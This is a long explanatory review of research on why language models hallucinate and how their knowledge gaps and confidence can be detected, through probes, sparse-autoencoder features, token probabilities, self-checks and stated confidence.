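- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and the true ones are equally likely to come up in text.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

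"Calibration" here means agreement between how often a model writes statements and how often such statements occur in natural text, regardless of the confidence the model reports. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would imitate natural text poorly. Kalai and Vempala therefore stress that their theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Post-training can reduce it by moving the model away from imitation.

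The formula works poorly for birthdays because each one has only 364 possible wrong answers. The third term becomes 300/364, or 0.82, which is larger than any realistic value of $\widehat{MF}$, so the formula no longer sets a limit. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues published a more general proof that also covers questions and the reply "I don't know". By their rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

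The newer proof treats the model as a device for sorting true statements from false ones. Mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Apart from an allowance for miscalibration, the model's error rate when it writes is then at least

$$2 \times \text{sorting error} - \frac{|\text{valid statements}|}{|\text{errors}|}$$

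If a birthday was not in the training text, a model can sort correct dates from incorrect ones no better than chance, with an error rate of 0.5. A model that always names a date will therefore be wrong at least 99.7% of the time (1 − 1/364). Picking one of 365 days at random would give about the same error rate, so general familiarity with birthdays helps little here.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that their limit can't be raised much, by describing an artificial model that is almost perfectly calibrated and makes false statements at a rate no higher than $\widehat{MF}$. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without the assumption that unseen facts are equally likely to come up, the limit no longer rules out any error rate once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

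The theorem also doesn't explain every false statement about an obscure subject. Most books and articles appear in several places, such as library catalogues and authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest the model's limited storage capacity as one cause of invented references.

### What a network outputs when it has nothing to go on

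Many researchers have assumed that a neural network behaves erratically on input unlike anything in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that it usually drifts towards a fixed answer. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar input, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The predictions moved towards the best constant guess, which is the answer that would have given the lowest average error in training if the network could not see its input at all:

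$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error that training reduces. The best constant guess for a network that classifies ten equally common digits is a probability of 10% for each digit. For a network that predicts a quantity with a margin of error, the best constant guess is roughly the average with a wide margin.

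Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that a neural network given unfamiliar input tends to output something close to the best constant guess, the single answer that would do best if the network ignored its input. They traced this to how a signal passes through the layers. Training shapes each layer to respond to patterns in familiar input. Unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until most of the output comes from constants that every layer adds regardless of input. Together, those constants come close to the best constant guess. There are exceptions, including images altered on purpose to fool the network. The only text model in the study was a small one that classified Amazon reviews.

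In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a language model's default response to questions beyond its knowledge comes from the unfamiliar examples in its finetuning. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which were beyond its knowledge. When the correct answers to those unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's predictions on new questions it didn't know approached 50% B and 50% C. When the answers were spread evenly over A to D, so were the model's guesses.

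A model can't learn a useful rule for questions it has no information about, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. If those answers tend to state names and dates confidently, the model learns to do so too.

The same happened with open trivia questions. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead used it for the same number of randomly chosen training questions, the model still gave that reply, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

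Rewards can also affect whether a model guesses or abstains by default. In one multiple-choice experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A blind guess among four options therefore scored −1.75 on average, compared with −3 for abstaining, and the model learned to guess. When there was no penalty for abstaining, it learned to abstain. Ordinary tests, which give no credit for "I don't know", create a similar incentive to guess.

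These results are a stronger reason than the storage limits to distrust remote claims. Blurred information would still be about the subject, whereas a default answer reflects the training examples and would be the same for any other subject the model lacked information about. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday look like default answers, since they have the right form but show no sign of information about Kalai. More hopefully, developers choose the training examples, so they can choose a more honest default.

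### Retreating to a general claim

People with partial knowledge usually give a less specific answer. Someone who has forgotten that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria, Australia, might say only that he was born in Australia. Kalai and colleagues describe this as a choice between "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn".

Most tests give no credit for correct but less specific answers. In their paper on the evaluation gap, Yona and colleagues gave each of about 12,000 existing questions correct answers at several levels of detail. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", they accept "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England". They score each answer on accuracy, where a match at any level counts, and on informativeness, where more general answers get less credit.

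When researchers let two of Google's PaLM 2 models answer normally, counting correct general answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave a specific answer, right or wrong. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what those answers had in common, and counting correct general answers now raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

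Combining the samples also worked better than telling the model to say "I don't know". The smaller model was wrong on 50% of questions when it answered normally. Both methods reduced that to roughly 36%, but the instruction left 20% of questions unanswered, while combining the samples left 7% unanswered and gave a correct general answer to another 20%.

For the larger model, strict accuracy fell steeply as subjects became more obscure, but accuracy stayed almost flat when correct answers at any level of detail counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that models still know something about rare subjects, but in less detail. This is the best evidence for trusting vague knowledge, but it probably overstates the case. General answers are easier to guess, as the Russian-sounding name shows, and these results don't separate what a model has learned about a person from what it can infer from the name.

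The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know. A speaker who can't do both should retreat to a less specific claim. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether models do this without help.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training text is public. They took about 4,500 facts, such as where a person was born or who owns a product, and made a second version of each with an invented name of a similar kind. For example, they replaced Allan Peiper with other Australian-sounding names. In a sample they checked, the real names typically appeared at least a hundred times in the training text and the invented ones hardly ever.

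A probe on the model's activations could distinguish real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 for models of more than 2 billion parameters. Another probe, on the activations just before the answer, could predict whether the answer would be specific or general. So the models had signals for whether a name was unfamiliar and how specific the answer would be, but they didn't connect the two. The 1.4- and 12-billion-parameter models overwhelmingly gave specific answers for both real and invented names.

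Srinivas and colleagues also checked whether the models gave wrong answers only because their first words had committed them to one. They compared the probability of a wrong specific answer with that of correct general ones. The smallest models assigned higher probability to the general answers, but larger models assigned higher probability to the specific one, and the difference grew when the prompt contained more background. The researchers suspect that the larger models learned this preference from the training text, since encyclopedias and news articles are usually specific.

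The comparison is weakened by general answers such as "his hometown" and "his birthplace", because people rarely write that a cyclist was born in his birthplace. A model may give such a sentence a low probability because the wording is odd, even if it would give "Australia" a higher one. The free answers are better evidence. All of this evidence comes from base models, which only continue text, so it shows that text prediction alone doesn't produce retreat, but leaves open what post-training can add.

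Assistants don't hedge enough to make up for the missing retreat. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Some of the questions didn't specify what or whom they were about. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they first stated their assumptions or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers.

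### One question at several levels of detail

In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, 1958, May 19, 1958 and August 15, 1958. The day and month differ, but the year is always the same.

The agreement on 1958 doesn't show how likely the year is to be right. Estimating that requires checked answers to similar questions. Suppose someone checked the model's birth years for many equally obscure economists, using only cases where its answers agreed on a year. Suppose that year was right 60% of the time, within two years 90% of the time, and within about a decade 98% of the time. These figures are invented, but the rest of the argument follows from them.

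If the model has no information about the day, its chance of getting the full date right is 60% divided by 365, or about 0.2%. For the month, it is 60% divided by 12, or 5%. The table compares the levels using the informativeness score of Yona and colleagues, set so that each step towards a more general answer halves the credit. A wrong answer gets no credit.

| Answer | Justified confidence | Credit if right | Expected credit |
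|---|---|---|---|
| March 22, 1958 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.002 |
| March 1958 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1958 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Between 1956 and 1960 | 90% | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Between about 1948 and 1968 | 98% | 0.0625 | 0.06 |

Under this scoring, the best answer is "probably 1958". A reader who would lose a lot from a mistake should prefer "between 1956 and 1960". The last answer is the safest, but it may not reflect any specific knowledge of Bils, since anyone who knew when his career began could have worked it out. He was born on December 1, 1958, so all three of ChatGPT's full dates were wrong but had the right year.

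A model that is unsure of a court's case number has little room to give a vaguer answer. If the number starts with the year and a code for the type of case, a model might infer those parts from what it knows about the dispute. The remaining digits record the order in which cases reached the court. Approximating them isn't useful, so a model that hasn't stored them should give the court and the year and leave the number out.

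## Signals inside a language model that it does not know something

A model can leave out a case number it hasn't stored only if something inside it differs between stored and missing facts. Srinivas and colleagues found such a difference between real and invented names in the Pythia models, but these models, which have had no post-training, didn't act on it. Some assistants decline questions about names they don't recognise, and researchers have partly explained how.

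### Probes and features

The simplest way to search a model's activations for a sign that it does not know something is to train a probe, a classifier that takes the activations as input. A researcher trains the probe to distinguish questions the model answers correctly from questions it gets wrong, then tests it on new questions. Even a probe that works may be detecting something that only correlates with knowledge, such as how famous the subject of the question is.

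A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$, picked from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $a_j$ is the strength of direction $j$. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the number of nonzero strengths, so only a few directions are active on any one token. Many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a sentiment, and researchers call them features. To test whether a model uses a feature, they steer the model by adding an amount $\alpha$ of the feature's direction, which changes $x$ to $x + \alpha d_j$, and see whether the answer changes.

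### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models for features that track whether the model knows a name. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown names and of known ones:

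$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.7. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, which rules out a feature that works only for, say, basketball players.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the training cutoff, the "unknown" feature was active more often and the "known" feature less often, as expected.

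The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declines some questions about unknown names without steering. When Ferrando and colleagues added more of the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of 100 such questions, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

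The steering is a crude test because the added vector was about twice as long as the model's own activation vector. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The change to the weights is better evidence that refusals normally depend on the feature, because it only removes something from the model.

These features also affect recall. When a model answers a question about a person, components called attention heads move facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer starts. They draw less on the name when it is unknown. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name made the heads draw less on the name, and adding the "known" feature made them draw more on it. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar could therefore fail to recall facts it has stored.

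The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before post-training taught Gemma to refuse. So the base model could already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training apparently connected that distinction to refusal. This would also explain why Pythia had the signal but did not refuse.

### The default "can't answer" pathway

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining turns out to be the default. The researchers traced how features strengthen or weaken one another when the model reads a question. They compared a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The pathway works roughly like this:

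1. Any question in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the push towards an apology.
3. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, it also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the features from the first two steps.
4. With those suppressed, the features for basketball determine the reply.

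When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Claude claimed quite consistently that he plays chess.

Declining by default makes sense because a model can't learn a separate feature for everything missing from its training data. It only needs features for what it does know, and it declines when those features are absent.

This account is incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Activating the "unknown name" features also didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan, though the equivalent change worked in Gemma.

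### A familiar name with no answer behind it

The pathway responds largely to whether the model recognises a name, but users usually want a particular fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined when the Anthropic researchers asked it for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. But when they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a famous AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write.

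Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers reduced the activity of the "known" features enough, Claude declined this question too. So the model recognised the name, which overrode its default of declining, but it had no correct paper to give. Once it was going to answer, a well-known paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess.

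The features in Gemma have the same weakness. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got as few as two facts about it right, so a feature chosen that way can't show whether the model would get a third one right.

If this mechanism is common, invented answers should be most frequent for moderately famous people, whose names are familiar enough to suppress the default but about whom the model has stored few facts. Completely obscure names should produce fewer invented answers, at least in a model with this kind of training. This is a prediction from a handful of traced prompts, not a measured pattern.

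### Predicting accuracy from the question alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested how much a model's processing of a name reveals about what it knows. They gave models the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the activations at the end of the name over three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. Their probe turns this average $z$ into a predicted share of correct answers about that subject:

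$$\text{predicted accuracy} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

$\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The experiment used about 3,500 subjects from PopQA, with around five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects that were not in its training data.

Across six models, the correlation between the probe's predicted accuracy and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68, so the probe accounted for between a third and a half of the variation. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. The probe also worked for free text, where its correlation with the share of correct claims in short biographies was 0.66 for one model and up to 0.77 for another. However, a rescaled measure of page views reached 0.65 for the first model, so there the probe was hardly a better predictor than the person's fame.

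A finetuning experiment gives better evidence that the probe doesn't just measure fame. Gottesman and Geva finetuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, using a separate run for each subject. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's prediction rose by 0.18, even though the subject had not become more famous.

The same experiment showed that the probe measures the facts a model has stored better than it predicts the answers the model will give. Finetuning on one subject made the model worse at others. For 85 of those, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, but the probe's prediction stayed at nearly 0.5. The model still had the facts, since accuracy returned almost to its old level when the researchers took the activations for the subject from a middle layer and bypassed most of the later layers. The probe's prediction can therefore be high even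 when the model answers wrongly, if the model has stored the facts but fails to recall them.

This probe takes little compute, since it needs one pass through a short prompt and no generated text. But it gives only one number per subject. It can predict that a model will get 55% of questions about Napoleon right, but not whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended. It also can't be used on questions that aren't about a named thing, such as how exercise affects mental health.

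Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes on whole questions to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each training question, labelled the disagreement as high or low, and trained a probe to predict that label from the model's activations. This requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own answers.

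The probes predicted high disagreement from activations near the end of a short answer, with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 depending on the model and test. They did only slightly worse with activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Checking for disagreement by sampling takes five to ten times as much computation per answer, while a probe adds almost none. Sampling still detected wrong answers better than the probes did.

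Some of the highest scores are misleading. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, many questions have a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for the model's answers to disagree. Kossen and colleagues think a probe could score well just by recognising that type of question. They ran a more convincing check on trivia questions by giving Llama 2 7B a passage that contained the answer. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its answers became much more consistent. The probe's estimated chance of high disagreement also fell, although the probe had never trained on questions with passages.

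A model's errors are easier to predict after it has given its answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes at different points in the text to predict errors. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, a test of pronouns and gender bias, and mathematics. The first row uses the model's output scores for the answer's tokens instead of a probe.

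| Signal | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

For trivia, the question-only probe was hardly better than the output score, but it is available early enough to stop an answer or start a search. The best place to read the signal was the exact answer, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Earlier studies had usually looked at the end of the reply.

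Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in a Gemma chat model whose activity just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements that information is missing, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

### Where truthfulness probes fail

A probe that works on trivia could be useful for obscure facts only if it also works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but this doesn't establish a general signal for truth, because the model's output scores, which need no training, did about as well in most cases. The scoring was also generous. The researchers counted a probe as successful even if it ranked right answers below wrong ones on a new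 dataset, but a user without graded answers wouldn't know to flip the scores.

The probes did transfer between some similar tasks, such as two trivia sets and a set of questions about film roles. This fits with models having separate signals for different skills. The probes may instead learn which topics a model tends to get right in the training questions. Such a probe would be of little use in a new area of knowledge until someone collected graded answers there.

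Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained to predict disagreement detected wrong answers on a new dataset better than probes trained to predict correctness. The average advantage was about 8 to 11 points of AUROC for three small models giving short answers, but only 2 points for Llama 2 70B giving long ones. They suggest that disagreement is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world.

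A disagreement probe can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time. Probes with other targets also detect consistent errors poorly. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in the answers. The probes recognised questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time.

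A consistent wrong answer might reflect a false fact the model has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model has the right fact but still confidently gives a wrong answer. They selected questions that models of 7 to 27 billion parameters answered correctly every time, then added text before the questions, such as a chatty request for help with a school project, or a story with a few spelling mistakes about two students taking a test. The models then got some of the questions wrong.

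Simhi and colleagues then measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classified as certain. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, across more prompts.

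These errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 on one trivia set, the high-certainty errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for errors picked at random. Post-training seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors were above 0.9.

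The researchers chose the prompts to cause errors, so these percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The measures also come from the model's output, so a probe on the activations might still catch some of the errors. But the results show that neither a stored fact nor a confident output guarantees a right answer.

### Whether "I don't know" reports an internal state

When a model writes "I don't know", it may be responding to an internal signal that it lacks the fact. Or it may have learned from post-training examples to give this answer after certain cues, such as a rare name or a request for an exact number. Both explanations predict "I don't know" answers on obscure subjects, so we can't tell from those answers which explanation is right. Steering the model by changing its activations doesn't settle the question either, because a rare-name cue also acts through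 the activations, so changing them would change the answer in both cases.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal to the model, not run through text the model has already written. The model must also have an internal representation of being in that state, so that the report isn't just a direct effect of the state on the model's words.

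Gemma's reports about names only partly meet these conditions. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name. Steering the familiarity features shifted its preference between "yes" and "no", so its reports depend on them. But without steering, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so the reports weren't accurate.

Lindsey tested Claude models by putting a known state into their activations and asking about it. In one example, he subtracted the activations for a control text from those for a text in capital letters, then added the difference to Claude Opus 4.1's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said it did, and linked the thought to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before its own output could have revealed it. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer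 and strength, and other models did worse.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude said the word was an accident. When he added the activations for "bread" to Claude's activations on the text before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's account of its intentions therefore drew on its earlier activations, and altering them made the account false.

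These results show that a model's activations can influence its reports about its internal state. They are weaker evidence that a model can report that it lacks a fact, because the experiments tested whether models could detect a concept that had been added. The default pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a model might do this, by apologising unless a familiarity signal appears. Lindsey also stresses that the models usually failed, and that they added details about their experience that nobody could check.

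Behavioural tests give mixed results. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, including a study in which Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to knowledge that comes from internal states and that outside observers don't have. Under this definition, a model's self-assessment needs no private information if a second model can predict the first model's errors just as well from the question alone. According to the review, Binder's results suggest that models have some introspective access but have difficulty predicting their own performance on difficult or unfamiliar tasks.

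Instead of asking models how confident they were, Ackerman had them play games in which they had to use their confidence to play well. The games were modelled on research with animals, which can't say how sure they are. Models could sometimes anticipate their own answers and act on that, with both factual and reasoning questions. A model can't do this by repeating a stock apology, but it could partly succeed by judging how hard a question looks. Song and colleagues, also in the review, tested models' introspection about their knowledge of language and reached a negative conclusion.

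Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, include a direct test of the knowledge boundary. A model first answers a very difficult exam question, and then says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of questions where the two match:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{right and "yes"} + \text{wrong and "no"}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The test is one of 15 in a benchmark that covers 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 out of 100 on every test. Random guessing would score 50 on this one. Most models scored well below the human participants on the group of tests that includes it.

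But a high score wouldn't prove much. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and always says "no" scores 80 without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model also sees its answer before judging it, so it could simply notice a weak argument in the text, and a judgment made that way would fail Lindsey's third condition.

A model's description of how it works can also be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as a school textbook would. Its features showed that one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude had apparently learned the explanation from people's writing and learned the method separately. A model could have learned when to say "I don't know" in the same way, from how people use the phrase in writing.

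The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two explanations. Refusals depend on signals that existed before post-training, and those signals carry some information about what the model has stored. But the best-understood signal is familiarity with a name, which is close to the rare-name cue. A model is therefore more believable when it says it doesn't know a person than when its answer implies that it knows a particular fact, as the Karpathy case shows.

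A better test would keep the name the same and change only what the model has stored. Gottesman and Geva used finetuning to test a probe this way, and the same design could test the model's own statements. After finetuning the model on a few facts about an obscure person, a researcher could ask for those facts and for others that the new text left out. The model's reports would depend on the name if it stopped saying "I don't know" for both, and on its knowledge if it kept saying so only for the facts left out.

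## How a confidence score is computed for a single answer

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights, which most companies don't release for their best models. Other methods score an answer using only the model's output. Some need the probability of each token, while others need only the text that any user sees.

### Token probability

The cheapest score uses the probabilities that a model computes anyway as it writes. Their product is the probability of the exact wording, but it shrinks as answers get longer. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten such tokens give 0.35, although the model was equally certain of every token. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean over the $n$ tokens, as *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) does:

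$$c = \bigl(P(a_1 \mid q) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})\bigr)^{1/n}$$

Both answers then score 0.9. But an average can hide one doubtful word among many easy ones. Suppose a model says that Mark Bils was born in 1958 in ten tokens, giving the year a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.73. The product is 0.046, much closer to the probability of the year, the only part in question.

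Neither problem arises on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Even there, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that replacing the last option with "none of the above" made Anthropic's otherwise well-calibrated large base models much less calibrated, and that the models chose this option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after post-training with human feedback and found them badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At this temperature, the model's raw scores are divided by 2.5 before being turned into probabilities, which spreads the probability more evenly over the options. The researchers warned that heavier post-training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

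*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that, for both language and image models, answers with higher token probabilities tend to be right more often, even if the probabilities aren't corrected. The main practical obstacle is getting these probabilities, which the companies selling the leading models often don't provide, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

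### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

This mostly avoids the problem of wording, because the verdict is a single letter however the model phrased its answer. It requires one extra pass through a short prompt. Where token probabilities are unavailable, a user can ask for the verdict many times and count how often it is "true". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests this variant alongside the original.

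With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 graded examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. This may be because a model's own wrong answers are selected from those it rates as plausible.

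Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared this kind of self-check with averaged token probability on small open models. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Model and test | Averaged token probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
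| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

The score of 0.363 is worse than chance, so TinyLlama tended to assign its wrong answers a higher probability of being true than its right ones. A misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer will probably also affect its check of that answer. Small changes in the prompt also affected the score. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B scored 0.548 with one wording and 0.620 with another.

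The gain for Qwen-7B on science questions is large partly because the baseline, averaged token probability, was barely better than chance there. Phalod also tried the product of the token probabilities, which needs no second pass, and found it often worked better on TruthfulQA.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows

P(True) scores an answer the model has already written, but an estimate can also be useful before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict how likely they were to answer a question correctly, and called this score P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small output to the network for the prediction and finetuned the whole model to match the score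 to the share of right answers.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK), its estimated probability that it knows the answer, was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On a test that asks for the missing last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.606, and its scores were consistently far too low. Including that task in training raised the AUROC to 0.853. Computing the score takes only one pass over the question, but training the model to produce it requires access to the model's weights and a large set of graded questions. Probes on internal activations are an alternative that takes less compute and doesn't change the weights.

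P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, beyond how hard a question is for any model. When the researchers trained two models of similar ability on different text, each model's P(IK) predicted its own results somewhat better than the other model's. But P(IK) forecasts success, which doesn't always require knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75.

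### A number stated in words

A model can also write its confidence into the reply, as "61%" or "medium confidence". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) compared this with token-based scores on arithmetic questions, using a model trained to state its confidence. Current assistants will state a percentage if asked. The method adds only a few tokens and works with any model that writes text.

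Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 for probabilities on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and not confident enough on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, so accuracy falls more than confidence as questions get harder.

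To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues had the models estimate how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that each estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from life tables. For the one-year margin, the models gave 34% on average, but the correct probability was under 10%. The average calibration error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. Across all margins, Claude Haiku 3 gave an average probability of about 80% when the correct average was 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was almost exactly correct.

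These results may overstate how well the reasoning models judge their own knowledge. The lifespan question states its margin of error, so a model can estimate the difficulty from the wording alone. Birthday questions give no such clue, because a question about an economist's birthday is worded just like one about a president's.

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Blind guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, because nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%.

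The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is easier to interpret when compared with the score from stating the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of questions, so stating 82.7% every time would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, which is better, so its stated confidence carried information about which answers were right.

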